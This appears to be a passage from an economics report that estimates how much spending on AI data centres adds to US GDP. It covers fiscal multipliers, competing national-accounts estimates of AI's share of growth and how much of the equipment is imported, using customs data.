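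Researchers disagree about whether government investment raises output more than government consumption does. Francis, Owyang and Thakkar (2024) separated changes in the total budget from changes in its composition, and found that a shift from government consumption to government investment raised both output and private investment. Ilzetzki and colleagues found no significant difference between the multipliers for consumption and investment in rich countries, but a larger multiplier for investment in developing ones.

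Boehm's argument is also weaker when the spending lasts. A firm can put off a building for a year more easily than for a decade. In the model, a permanent increase in government investment has a multiplier of 1.55, above the 1.11 for consumption, because the new public capital makes private firms more productive.

### Multipliers for American states

Other economists compare regions within a country. Nakamura and Steinsson (2014), in *Fiscal Stimulus in a Monetary Union*, used military contracts by state from 1966 to 2006. Politicians may steer contracts to struggling states, which would bias a direct comparison of contracts and output. Nakamura and Steinsson therefore used differences in states' exposure to national military build-ups, which follow events such as the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and affect some states far more than others. During the Vietnam draw-down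 of 1966–71, for example, California lost contracts worth 2.5 percent of its output and Illinois only about 1 percent. The method assumes that the United States doesn't start a military build-up because California is doing badly relative to Illinois.

One study estimated that when a state's military contracts rose by 1 percent of its output relative to other states, its output rose by about 1.5 percent relative to theirs. The main estimates ranged from 1.4 to 1.9 percent, and a simpler method gave 2.5 percent or more.

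Nakamura and Steinsson's state multiplier of 1.5 differs from a national multiplier because their regression removes anything that happens to all states in the same year, including the Federal Reserve's response. If a bomber contract pushes up prices in California, the Fed can't raise interest rates for California alone. A state is in this respect like a small country with a fixed exchange rate, and the estimate is close to the 1.4 that Ilzetzki and colleagues found for countries with fixed exchange rates. The Fed can raise rates for the whole country, so the national multiplier could be much lower.

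Spending also crosses state borders. About 30 percent of what people in a typical American region consume comes from other regions, which makes the regions about as open to trade as Spain. This spending raises output elsewhere in the country, which lowers the state multiplier relative to the national one. Workers who move in from elsewhere raise it, and so, slightly, does the fact that taxpayers in other states pay for most of the government spending.

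Chodorow-Reich (2019), in *Geographic Cross-Sectional Fiscal Spending Multipliers*, weighed these differences in a review of regional studies, whose average multiplier was about 1.8. He concluded that the national multiplier should be at least about 1.7 if the spending is deficit-financed and the central bank doesn't respond, now or later. This estimate applies less well to AI investment, because the Fed can respond to an investment boom at any time. The argument also assumes a closed economy, in which money that leaves one state is spent in another, whereas money spent on imports from Taiwan leaves the country.

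### Claims about local data-centre jobs

Someone estimating how many jobs a data centre will bring to a state might use a regional multiplier. Chodorow-Reich reanalysed the 2009 US stimulus and found that it created roughly one job-year (one job lasting a year) for every $50,000 spent. At that rate, Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion training campus would support 164,000 job-years.

That figure is far too high, because the stimulus money mostly bought work done nearby. Nakamura and Steinsson found a similar pattern for military contracts, which moved almost one for one with shipments from each state's factories. Most of a data centre's budget, by contrast, goes to equipment made elsewhere. Leaving out the $5.6 billion of computing equipment reduces the estimate to 52,000 job-years. Output per worker in current dollars has also nearly doubled since 2009, so the same multiplier now supports about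 half as many jobs per dollar, which reduces the estimate to fewer than 30,000 job-years. Some of the cooling and electrical equipment will also come from outside the state, which lowers the estimate further.

Even a correct estimate for the state would not measure the national gain. If the campus draws electricians from Ohio to Virginia, the regression estimate includes both Virginia's gain and Ohio's loss, because it measures the gap between the two states. It leaves out the effects of higher interest rates or builders' wages across the country. A governor can reasonably cite a regional estimate for jobs in the state, after removing the imported equipment, but adding up such estimates across states would overstate the national total.

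### What carries over to AI capital spending

Government purchases and AI spending differ most in import content. Imports made up about 61 percent of spending on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, which leaves 39 cents of domestic production per dollar. The table shows the main estimates multiplied by 0.39.

| Spending and place | Estimated multiplier | GDP per dollar spent on an AI campus |
|---|---|---|
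| Government consumption, high-income countries, long run | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Government consumption, closed economies, long run | 1.1 | 0.43 |
| Government consumption, floating currencies, long run | −0.69 | −0.27 |
| Government investment, 17 OECD countries, after two years | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Military contracts, one US state relative to others | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| US as a whole, if the central bank does not respond | 1.7 or more | 0.66 or more |

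The figures in the last column are slightly too close to zero because the estimates already account for the government's own small imports. Correcting for an 11 percent import share would raise 0.43 to 0.48. The rows differ mainly in what the central bank and other investors did. The regional figures are the least suitable for the whole country because they leave out the Fed's response. None of these estimates implies that a dollar spent on a campus raises American GDP by a full dollar. For that, the multiplier on the domestic part would have to be about 2.6.

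The crowding out Boehm describes could lower the effect further. It is concentrated in construction and power, the part of the budget that adds most to GDP. Data-centre builders compete with housebuilders, factories and hospitals for electricians and transformers, which gives those competitors a reason to postpone projects if they can. When AI companies outbid others for memory chips, the buyers who wait are mostly postponing imports, so American output hardly changes. If the boom lasts into the 2030s, as Van Nieuwerburgh projects, fewer of those competing with data centres for labour and equipment will be able to wait until it ends.

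The Mundell–Fleming offset also applies only to the domestic part of the spending, because an imported server creates no extra domestic income to push up interest rates and the dollar.

A government that spends more today may raise taxes later, and households that foresee this spend less, whereas companies' spending brings no such tax bill. But Chodorow-Reich notes that households which plan ahead would spread the cost of a temporary programme over many years, so the difference in any one year is small. The estimates for heavily indebted governments, where Ilzetzki and colleagues found a long-run multiplier of −3, don't apply to companies' spending if the reason is fear of sudden budget cuts and tax rises. Corporate borrowing also has a drawback, because companies compete with other borrowers for funds.

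Rising share prices are the main reason the effect could exceed the figures in the table. The AI boom has come with large gains for shareholders, who may spend some of them, whereas a military contract does little for most households' wealth. That spending would add to GDP whether or not the servers were imported, and most of it, like other household spending, would go to domestic producers.

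## National accounts: AI's share of growth before and after imports

The multiplier applies to the domestic production that AI spending adds before anyone respends the income. The closest official measure is AI's contribution to growth after subtracting imports. Estimates for all or part of 2025 range from "basically zero" to 92 percent of growth. Most of the analysts used the same BEA tables, so the estimates differ mainly because the analysts added and subtracted different lines.

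### How analysts compute a growth contribution

Soto and colleagues give the formula in the appendix to their July 2026 Federal Reserve note. For any category of spending,

Contribution = 100 × [4 × s₀ × g + s₁ × ((1 + G)⁴ − 1 − 4G)]

Here s₀ and s₁ are the category's shares of GDP in the previous and current quarters, and g and G are the inflation-adjusted growth rates of the category and of GDP over the current quarter. Multiplying by 4 turns a quarterly change into an annual rate. BEA compounds GDP growth over four quarters instead of multiplying it by four, and the last term distributes the small difference among the categories.

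Suppose companies' spending on computers equals 1 percent of GDP and grows 10 percent in a quarter. Ignoring compounding, which is negligible here, this spending adds 100 × 4 × 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.4 percentage points, to annualized GDP growth. If computer imports also equal 1 percent of GDP and grow 8 percent, they subtract 0.32 points, leaving a net contribution of 0.08 points.

Companies' spending on computers and peripheral equipment rose 18 percent, from an annual rate of $325 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $384 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Soto and colleagues estimate that it contributed 0.59 percentage points to annualized GDP growth. With GDP at about $31 trillion, this implies that the spending grew roughly 14 percent after inflation. Higher prices account for the rest of the rise.

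GDP tables don't separate imported computers bought by companies from those bought by households, so Soto and colleagues multiply the import figure by the share of capital goods in total imports of capital and consumer goods. If that share is 0.6, the 0.32 points in the example shrink to 0.19, and the net contribution rises from 0.08 to 0.21. This probably scales imports down too far, because clothes and medicines make up a good part of consumer imports and lower the share without affecting who buys imported computers.

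AI spending contributed an estimated 0.73 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for computer imports, according to the note's figures as reported by Axios. In the data file that Soto and colleagues published, software added 0.53 points, data-centre construction 0.03, power facilities 0.03 and computers 0.59, for a total of 1.18 before imports and 0.73 after. Menzie Chinn's Econbrowser post *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* gives a net figure of 0.63 points from the same note, out of growth of 1.6 percent, while Axios compares 0.73 with growth of 2.1 percent. With either pair of figures, AI-related investment accounts for between a third and two-fifths of that quarter's growth.

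### Why early 2025 produced such large shares

Furman found that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, although they made up only 4 percent of GDP, Fortune reported. Growth was unusually low, averaging 1.6 percent at an annual rate, because GDP shrank 0.6 percent in the first quarter before growing 3.8 percent in the second. The contribution from equipment and software, about 1.5 points, was therefore nearly all of the growth. If the economy had grown at 3 percent, the same contribution would have been half.

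Furman's calculation also divides spending on both foreign and American equipment by growth in GDP, which includes only American production. The resulting share can easily exceed 100 percent.

Furman doubted that the economy would have stood still without the boom. He thought interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and that growth elsewhere might have made up very roughly half of the loss. He told Buyside Digest that the country would also have imported fewer chips.

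*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, put AI's share of GDP growth at 39 percent, using data through the third quarter of 2025. Gizmodo attributed that figure to the third quarter alone, but Ovide (2026), who interviewed Rubinton, wrote in *Goldman Sachs, Others, Say AI Contributed "Basically Zero" To 2025 US Economy* that it covers the first nine months of the year. The quarterly figures support Ovide. *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* (Peerlabs, 2026), a secondary compilation, lists St. Louis estimates of AI's quarterly contribution ranging from 0.48 to 1.30 percentage points, with 0.48 in the third quarter. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent that quarter, so AI's share was only about 11 percent.

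Rubinton and Patro counted information-processing equipment, software, research and development, and data-centre construction, according to Wells (2026) in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*. They did not subtract imports. Rubinton stands by the figure but told Ovide that it is probably the maximum, since some of the software, computers and research had nothing to do with AI. She also thinks the figures for early 2025 made AI look more important than it was because companies were rushing to import goods before new tariffs.

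### Estimates after subtracting imports

Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to US growth in the first quarter of 2025 before subtracting technology imports, and almost 0.3 points after. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. They put the average at around 20 percent of growth, though the rounded figures give a share closer to 15 percent. US consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points over the same three quarters.

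Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, went further, saying in an Atlantic Council interview that AI investment had "basically zero" effect on growth in 2025, as reported in TechRadar's *'Basically zero'*. He argued, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that most AI equipment is imported, so the entries for investment and net exports cancel. Joseph Politano, an independent analyst cited in Ovide's article, estimated that AI contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that year's 2.2 percent growth.

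Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* estimates that AI contributed 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2025. It argues that the zero estimate leaves out buildings, non-computer equipment, and spending on AI services that statisticians record as investment. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) also gives 0.4 points, but "through various channels", so its figure may include more than investment.

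Estimates for 2026 vary at least as much as earlier ones. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), by an economist at the bank ING, calculates the share of year-on-year growth in the second quarter of 2026 that came from technology investment. The share is 50 percent under the broadest definition, 44 percent counting only computers, software and data centres, and 36 percent after subtracting net imports of computers and semiconductors. Knightley considers the last figure the fairest, lowers it slightly to account for ordinary office computers, and concludes that AI accounts for about a third of growth.

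In Chinn's breakdown of growth in the third quarter of 2026, published in Econbrowser, investment in computers and software and imports of computers and semiconductors roughly cancel out. In the accounting sense, nearly all of that quarter's growth therefore came from other spending. An earlier Econbrowser post, *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), found a similar pattern in other quarters, with one exception.

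Goldman forecasts that AI spending will reach an annual rate of $1.4 trillion, nearly 4 percent of GDP, by the end of 2027, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). Goldman expects this spending to add 0.6 percentage points to growth in 2027, or only 0.2 points without semiconductor investment.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts as AI | Imports subtracted | Result |
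|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Fortune | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | None | 92% of growth |
| Rubinton and Patro | First nine months of 2025 | The same, plus research and data-centre construction | None | 39% of growth |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information-processing equipment, software | Technology imports | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points |
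| Hatzius (Goldman), in TechRadar | 2025 | AI investment | AI equipment | "Basically zero" |
| Politano, in Ovide | 2025 | AI-related spending | AI equipment | 0.2 points |
| Morningstar | 2025 | AI investment, including buildings and some AI services | AI equipment | 0.4 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centres, power | Net imports of computers, scaled down | 0.73 points (1.18 before imports) |
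| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centres | Net imports of computers and semiconductors | 36% of growth (44% before imports) |
| Chinn, in Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Computers, software | Computers and semiconductors | About zero |
| Goldman, in Reuters | 2027 (forecast) | AI hardware and intellectual property | AI equipment | 0.2 points, or 0.6 with semiconductors |

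### Four choices that explain most of the gap

The Federal Reserve data file lets readers change one choice at a time while keeping the numbers fixed. The table below averages the four quarters of 2025. The last row removes the scaling factor for imports, assuming it was 0.6.

| Version of the 2025 estimate | Average contribution, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Software, data centres, power and computers, no imports subtracted | 0.80 |
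| The same, minus scaled-down net imports of computers | 0.52 |
| The same, without software | 0.21 |
| The same, with net imports at full weight | 0.03 |

The top row lies within the range of the St. Louis quarterly estimates, the third matches Politano's estimate, and the bottom row matches Hatzius's "basically zero". Some of that agreement is luck, because the sources used somewhat different categories. But each of these answers can be reached without an arithmetical mistake. In the third row, imports offset 57 percent of the hardware and construction, close to the 61 percent import content calculated earlier for Van Nieuwerburgh's training campus. In the last row, they offset about 95 percent.

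Software makes up more than half of the 0.52. Companies write most of their software domestically or buy it from American firms, so it adds to growth with little import drag, and including it nearly always raises the estimate of AI's net contribution. Its inclusion is debatable because not all software spending relates to AI. Knightley concedes this but assumes that most of the recent increase does.

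The Fed's figures make that assumption look doubtful. Software added an average of about 0.3 percentage points to growth per quarter in 2022, nearly all of it before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, and about 0.3 points in 2025. If 2022 was normal, AI added nothing to software's contribution in 2025. If 2023 and 2024, when the average was 0.12 points, were normal, AI added just under 0.2 points. The choice of baseline hardly matters for computers, whose average contribution was about zero in 2022 and 2023 and 0.45 points in 2025.

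Estimates differ in which imports they subtract. Soto and colleagues subtract computers, peripherals and parts but not semiconductors, which the trade statistics list separately. Chinn subtracts both, and MRB Partners, whose estimates Peerlabs lists, also subtracts telecom equipment, which lowers its figure for 2025 from 0.9 points to between 0.4 and 0.5. No version is exactly right, because some imported chips go into AI servers assembled in the United States and others go into cars. Subtracting all of them counts the carmakers' chips as AI imports, and subtracting none ignores the imported chips in domestic servers.

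According to Knightley, the trade deficit in computers, peripherals and semiconductors rose from $20 billion a month to more than $40 billion over two years. That is an average increase of about 0.4 percent of GDP a year. Yet subtracting imports lowers his estimate of AI's share of growth by only 8 percentage points, or about 0.2 points of GDP growth if the economy grew by 2 to 3 percent. Prices probably explain much of the difference. Because chip prices have surged, Knightley adjusts imports with a price index for electronic components, which turns a large rise in dollars into a smaller rise in volume. He is right to adjust, since GDP growth measures volume, but the result depends on how well the index tracks the price of AI servers.

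Chinn points out in Econbrowser's *AI Related Imports Flattens Out, Investment Decelerates* (2026) that adding BEA's inflation-adjusted series for computers and software gives the wrong total when their relative price has changed substantially. The series measure each category at 2017 prices, and import prices for computers rose about 15 percent faster than software prices over the previous year. The Federal Reserve formula avoids this problem by weighting each category's growth by its share of current spending.

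In the Fed's data, net imports subtracted 0.49 percentage points from growth in the first quarter of 2025, 0.01 in each of the next two quarters and 0.61 in the fourth. Computer investment added between 0.34 and 0.57 points in every quarter. The most likely explanation is that companies spent the middle of the year installing servers they had imported before the tariffs. Carpinelli and colleagues report that computer imports grew at an annual rate of 236 percent in the first quarter, while investment in computers grew at 104 percent. The net contribution was 1.01 points in the second quarter and 0.14 in the fourth. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, as Knightley does, removes most of this noise.

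### Chips that the investment figures miss

Even a careful choice of categories can't capture spending that the tables leave out. BEA treats semiconductors as inputs to other products, so a chip enters GDP only when somebody buys the finished product that contains it, such as a laptop. Lichtenberg (2025) describes Goldman's argument that this rule works badly for AI in *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*.

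Suppose a cloud company imports $100 of AI chips and its own staff build them into servers for its data centre. Customs records show the $100 import, but the investment figures may omit the chips because nobody sells a finished server. In that case, the expenditure formula subtracts the import without adding the matching investment, and measured GDP falls by $100 although American output has not changed. Imports lower measured GDP only when investment omits them in this way. The income measure of GDP avoids this particular error because it never subtracts imports.

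Carpinelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why statisticians might misclassify the servers. Companies buy them under confidential long-term contracts, which makes them hard to tell apart from ordinary computer imports. Server prices also change quickly, as does the computing power a given price buys.

Goldman has tried to measure the gap by starting from company revenues instead of BEA's tables. Its economists subtracted price increases, foreign sales of equipment made abroad, and imported inputs. They concluded that AI had raised "true" GDP by $160 billion between 2022 and mid-2025, or about 0.3 points of growth a year. Official GDP included only $45 billion of this, or about 0.1 points a year. For 2026, Goldman again estimated 0.3 points of true growth and 0.1 points of measured growth, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). The forecasts for 2027 are 0.6 and 0.2 points.

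Morningstar finds a smaller gap for 2025, 0.6 points instead of 0.4. If Goldman is right about 2027, official statistics will omit about $125 billion of output that year. But Goldman's estimate depends on how much of a chip designer's revenue counts as American production, which can't be determined from company accounts. "Basically zero" describes the official figures for 2025, which Goldman's own economists think are too low.

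### Income from running the data centres

A data centre enters GDP first through its construction and then, once it opens, through the computing time its owner sells. Carpinelli and colleagues argue that these sales could soon add as much to GDP as the original investment spending. Their argument depends on data centres running close to full capacity, a new one earning back its cost in about a year, and most of the services going to final users.

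The payback estimate starts from one rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The rack costs about $3 million, and land, building, electrical systems, cooling and other items bring the total to $4.5 million. In October 2025, cloud companies' advertised prices for such a rack came to between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. Electricity, maintenance and other running costs are about $190,000 a year. At the lowest advertised price, the rack pays for itself in a little over eight months, so an estimate of one year leaves some margin for error.

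Carpinelli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of writing the cloud software, overheads, idle hours, broken chips, and discounts for large customers on long contracts, all of which the margin has to cover. They also leave out some extra income from storage and networking. To pay back in exactly one year, the rack must earn 71 percent of the lowest advertised price, averaged over every hour of the year. If customers rent it 80 percent of the time and pay half that price, the payback takes 1.8 years.

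Company totals also suggest that the spending takes more than a year to pay back. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft spent about $191 billion on capital projects in 2024, according to the Fed's data file. Carpinelli and colleagues put the three companies' cloud revenue at around $350 billion over the four quarters to autumn 2025, growing at well above 20 percent. If growth was 25 percent, revenue rose by $70 billion, which would pay back the 2024 spending in 2.7 years, before running costs. Some of the spending went on things that nobody rents, such as Amazon's warehouses, and if only half of it built rentable capacity, the payback falls to 1.4 years. Morningstar's estimate of US sales of AI services in 2025, perhaps $100 billion, is also small compared with the $248 billion that the large technology companies spent in 2024.

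Rents are also likely to fall as newer chips arrive. Feedbagel's *Measuring the AI Economy*, a summary of research on US AI output, reports that spending on AI computing grew over 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025 while capacity grew over 200 percent. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that the price of a unit of computing fell by about a fifth a year.

The argument would still hold if the payback were slower, because construction itself adds little to domestic output. With an import content of 61 percent, each dollar spent on a campus adds 39 cents of American production a single time. A campus with a payback of 2.6 years earns 39 cents per dollar spent every year, and nearly all of that is value added because running costs are low. With a slower payback, the chips would have to stay in use for more than 2.6 years, which is plausible because owners can move older chips to less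 demanding work.

The assumption about final users is weaker. Only final sales count directly towards GDP, and Carpinelli and colleagues know of no data on how sales divide between final and intermediate use. The final sales that can be identified are small. Knightley cites bank data in which 2 to 3 percent of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. For about 130 million households, that is roughly $1 billion a year. Exports of computer services, which include cloud computing, ran at an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and had risen 11 percent in a year, an increase of about $8 billion. (Knightley gives $22 billion "annualised" for 2026, which looks like a quarterly figure.)

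Most of the rest must be investment, if it counts towards GDP at all. When OpenAI rents Amazon's computers to train a model, statisticians can record the cost as investment in intellectual property, and Morningstar makes a similar point about AI services. But the software and research lines already include that money. Rubinton and Patro counted software and research as AI investment, so adding data centres' sales to their total would count some of the same dollars twice.

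Industry data provide a partial check because they measure value added in the United States directly and need no correction for imports. Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, slightly more than the 0.3 and 0.6 from investment net of imports. They interpret the difference as a sign that sales of services are already showing up in GDP. This evidence is weak because the largest part of the second-quarter figure, 0.38 points, came from computer systems design, an industry whose programmers and consultants often do work unrelated to AI data centres.

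## Trade statistics: how much of the equipment is foreign

The estimate of 0.61 for a training campus's import content assumes that 90 percent of the computing equipment is foreign and that everything else is American. Customs records are an imperfect check on both assumptions. They show what a shipment contains and its value when it enters the country, but not who will use it or which firms earned the money, and no customs category covers AI.

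### What counts as an AI import

Every good imported into the United States has a ten-digit product code. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a large language model in *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026) to decide which codes are related to AI. The model compared each code with descriptions of American industries and rated its relevance to AI as high, medium or low. It made 18,364 of these decisions and rated 645 codes high, according to Horwich's *Much more than microchips* (2026). Waugh got similar results when he reworded the instructions and when he replaced the language model with a cruder matching method.

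Goods under the 645 codes made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023. Their value grew 73 percent over those two years, while other imports grew 3 percent. Computer hardware accounts for about half of the total. *How AI Boosts International Trade* (Conversable Economist, 2026) lists the rest as electrical, networking and cooling equipment and specialty materials. Mexico and Taiwan each supply about a quarter. China supplies less than a tenth, less than either Vietnam or Thailand.

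Horwich puts these imports at $379 billion in 2025, but that must be the 2023 figure, because Waugh's other numbers only add up if the 2025 total was about $654 billion. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, a group that campaigns for tariffs, gives a separate count of similar size. It puts 2025 imports of data-centre equipment at $159 billion from Taiwan, $142 billion from Mexico and $86 billion from Vietnam.

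Dividing Waugh's total by AI capital spending would overstate μ, because most of the 645 products in that total have other uses. The cooling systems in data centres, for example, also go into apartment buildings, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost*. The total is $654 billion, far more than the worldwide capital spending of the five largest spenders in 2025, so the division would put μ well above 1.

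*The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, by Federal Reserve Board economists De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), uses a much narrower list of only three product codes, which cover servers, their main boards, graphics cards and parts. World trade in these goods came to $272 billion in the first half of 2025, up 65 percent from a year earlier, and made up about 2 percent of all goods trade. The World Trade Organization's list of roughly 100 AI-related products, which includes raw silicon and chip-making machines, made up about 15 percent.

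Even the narrow list has problems. There is a ten-digit code for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, but US imports under it are far too small to match what TSMC makes for Nvidia. De Soyres and colleagues think most GPUs arrive inside servers or on graphics cards, under other codes. Countries also classify the same shipments differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each reported about $13 billion of trade with the other in the three codes, but American officials put most of it under complete processing units, while Taiwanese officials put more of it under boards and parts. Adding the three codes together avoids that disagreement.

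### Would the trade deficit have been $200 billion smaller?

Waugh's most quoted result is that the US goods deficit would have been nearly $200 billion smaller in 2025 without the AI boom. Bove (2026), in *The AI boom is single-handedly carrying the U.S. import market*, explains that Waugh assumed trade in AI-related goods would otherwise have grown since 2023 at the same rate as other trade. Imports would then have been $265 billion lower and exports $71 billion lower, reducing the actual deficit of $1.2 trillion by $194 billion, or 16 percent.

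The weak point of Waugh's estimate is its comparison with other goods, which the Trump administration taxed more heavily. At the end of 2025 the effective tariff rate was 4.5 percent on AI-related goods and 12.1 percent on the rest. About 69 percent of AI-related imports by value were on at least one exemption list, chiefly the one for consumer electronics. The lower tariffs alone would probably have made AI-related imports grow faster than the others. Each 10 percentage points of growth that would have happened without the AI boom lowers Waugh's estimate by $38 billion. If AI-related imports would have grown 20 percent without the boom, its effect on the deficit falls from $194 billion to about $128 billion. But the two groups of goods moved together until early 2024 and then diverged, a year before the new tariffs, so tariffs can't explain most of the gap.

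Copper is a smaller problem. Waugh's list includes refined copper cathodes, whose import value rose 150 percent after 2023, and he argues that a list limited to chips would miss them. But traders were rushing copper into the United States in 2025 to beat a threatened tariff. *China feels the ripple effect of US copper tariff trade* describes 121,000 tonnes leaving Chinese warehouses for America in seven months. Some of the copper in Waugh's total therefore has nothing to do with data centres, though copper is probably a small part of the $265 billion.

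Waugh calls the calculation a simple accounting exercise. It holds everything else fixed, but without the AI boom other companies would probably have invested more, partly in imported machines, which would have offset some of the reduction in the trade deficit.

The tariffs hardly affect μ. A company that pays 4.5 percent duty on a $100 server spends $104.50, of which $4.50 goes to the US Treasury, and this lowers the import share to 0.96. The duty leads to no further spending unless the government spends it. The administration has also kept most AI hardware out of later tariffs. In April 2026 it excluded GPU boards, accelerator cards and server racks from its tariffs on metal products, according to CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*.

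### Goods that cross the border more than once

US imports of computers, peripherals and parts have reached nearly $600 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). Companies' investment in computers is about $400 billion. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that companies import about 150 percent of the computers they buy.

Part of the explanation is that households buy imported laptops too. The larger part is that the same chips can enter the country twice. Suppose a $50 board arrives in Texas from Taiwan, goes on to a factory in Mexico, and returns inside a $100 server. Customs records $150 of imports and $50 of exports. The gross import share is 150 percent, and the net share, imports minus exports, is 100 percent. If a Texas firm adds $5 of testing before the board goes to Mexico, exports rise to $55 and the net share falls to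 95 percent, which correctly reflects the $5 of American work in the server.

US computer exports have recently grown from around $50 billion in 2023 to over $150 billion, and Epoch AI attributes most of the growth to foreign-made parts on their way to assembly plants in Mexico and elsewhere. Foxconn has supplied OpenAI's Stargate data centres by this route. Waugh also thinks some AI-related trade with Mexico crosses the border several times. Other parts go straight from Asia to Mexico. S&P Global (2026) reports that Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose 146 percent in the year to June 2026, led by computer servers.

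The net share is therefore the better guide to μ, and it is close to 100 percent for computers. It is imperfect because exporting an American-made server to a bank in Toronto lowers US net imports but has no bearing on what companies install in Virginia. Household purchases distort it in the opposite direction. The 90 percent that the Federal Reserve economists Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff use for high-tech equipment looks reasonable as a share of customs value.

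### Customs value and foreign value added

Customs officers assign the full price of an imported good, its customs value, to one country. Under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, that country may not be where the parts were made. Atlantic Council's *Mexico can turn USMCA pressure into an industrial opportunity* explains that a server assembled in Mexico counts as Mexican even if its main board, memory, power supply and case all come from elsewhere. It loses that status only if the foreign inputs are already complete computers.

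μ depends heavily on whether some of a server's price recorded as foreign is actually American, but not on whether the foreign part is Mexican or Taiwanese. VerWey (2018), in *Global Value Chains*, made this point about ordinary chips at the US International Trade Commission. By an industry estimate, design accounted for about 45 percent of a chip's value, manufacturing for 45 percent, and final assembly and testing for 10 percent. Yet the United States recorded large chip deficits with countries such as Malaysia and Vietnam, which did only the last step but were credited with the chip's full value. VerWey thought that statistics on services exports might pick up part of the American design work.

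Trade statistics capture almost none of the American value added in AI chips. In an example from Epoch AI, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip manufactured and packaged, then sells it for $40,000 to a foreign server maker. The server maker puts the chip in a server and charges an American data centre $50,000 for it. American value added is $30,000, but the United States records $50,000 of investment, $50,000 of imports and no exports.

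The $30,000 doesn't fit any export category. Statistics on goods exports start from customs records, and this chip never leaves an American port. Nvidia doesn't license its designs to TSMC, so there is no payment for intellectual property, and money flows only from Nvidia to TSMC. The "merchanting" category covers American firms that buy goods abroad and resell them abroad in the same condition. It doesn't apply here because Nvidia buys bare pieces of silicon and has them packaged into finished chips before selling them.

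The international guidelines for national accounts treat a good as traded when its owner changes, wherever the good is, so in such cases the United States would record an import from TSMC followed by an export to the server maker. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Factoryless Goods Producers* (2014) accepted that ownership was the better basis for the statistics but announced no plans to adopt it in the main US accounts, because customs forms don't cover sales of goods that never enter the United States. Epoch AI adds that critics also objected that counting foreign-made goods as American exports would interfere with efforts to promote domestic factory work. Taiwan does follow the guidelines and leaves Nvidia's margin out of its own GDP, so the margin is missing from the world total.

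### A $100 server, recorded five ways

Suppose an American cloud company pays $100 for a server assembled in Mexico. The American chip designer pays a Taiwanese factory $15 to make the chips, sells them for $55 and keeps $40, the same margin as in the example at the start of this report. The memory makers and the Mexican assembler earn the other $45. Investment rises by $100 in every row of the table, and the last column is net imports divided by investment.

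| Where the designer's $40 appears | US exports | US imports | Change in measured GDP | Apparent μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a markup on a sale inside the US | $0 | $60 | +$40 | 0.60 |
| In goods exports, following the guidelines | $55 | $115 | +$40 | 0.60 |
| In services exports, as a licence fee | $40 | $100 | +$40 | 0.60 |
| In the profit of a foreign subsidiary | $0 | $100 | $0 | 1.00 |
| Nowhere | $0 | $100 | $0 | 1.00 |

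In the first row, the designer has the whole server made abroad, imports it at its cost of $60 and sells it for $100. Apple's American sales work this way. The phone enters the country at the price Apple paid Foxconn, and Apple adds its markup afterwards. When Apple sells abroad, it usually goes through a foreign affiliate that sends the markup home as a payment for intellectual property, as in the licence-fee case. An analyst who looked only at trade in goods would miss that payment and put μ at 1.

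If the designer has moved its patents to a foreign subsidiary, the $40 counts as the subsidiary's output. American GDP doesn't change, so μ is 1 for GDP. Gross national income, which includes what residents earn abroad, rises by $40 minus any foreign tax.

Part of Nvidia's margin on networking equipment counts as Israeli output, so that part of an American buyer's spending is foreign. When Nvidia bought the Israeli networking company Mellanox, it kept the operation as a separate accounting unit, and TSMC makes the unit's chips in Taiwan. Israel's statisticians count the sales as Israeli exports although the goods never enter the country. Israeli GDP grew 3.5 percent in 2025 with these exports, which are mostly Nvidia's, and 2.1 percent without them, according to Globes' *Israel's GDP growth reflects fast-rising Nvidia revenue* (2026). Calcalist reports that the gap has become large enough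 that the statistics office now also publishes GDP without such goods.

The last row describes most of Nvidia's sales to foreign server makers. Measured GDP doesn't change, but American output rises by $40 and the correct μ is 0.60. The income measure of GDP includes the $40 because it counts Nvidia's profits and wages directly. But comparing the two measures can't confirm the size of the gap, because the income measure has errors too. In early 2026 it was 0.9 percent lower than GDP, although the Nvidia margin missing from GDP should have made it higher.

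### From customs shares to a value for μ

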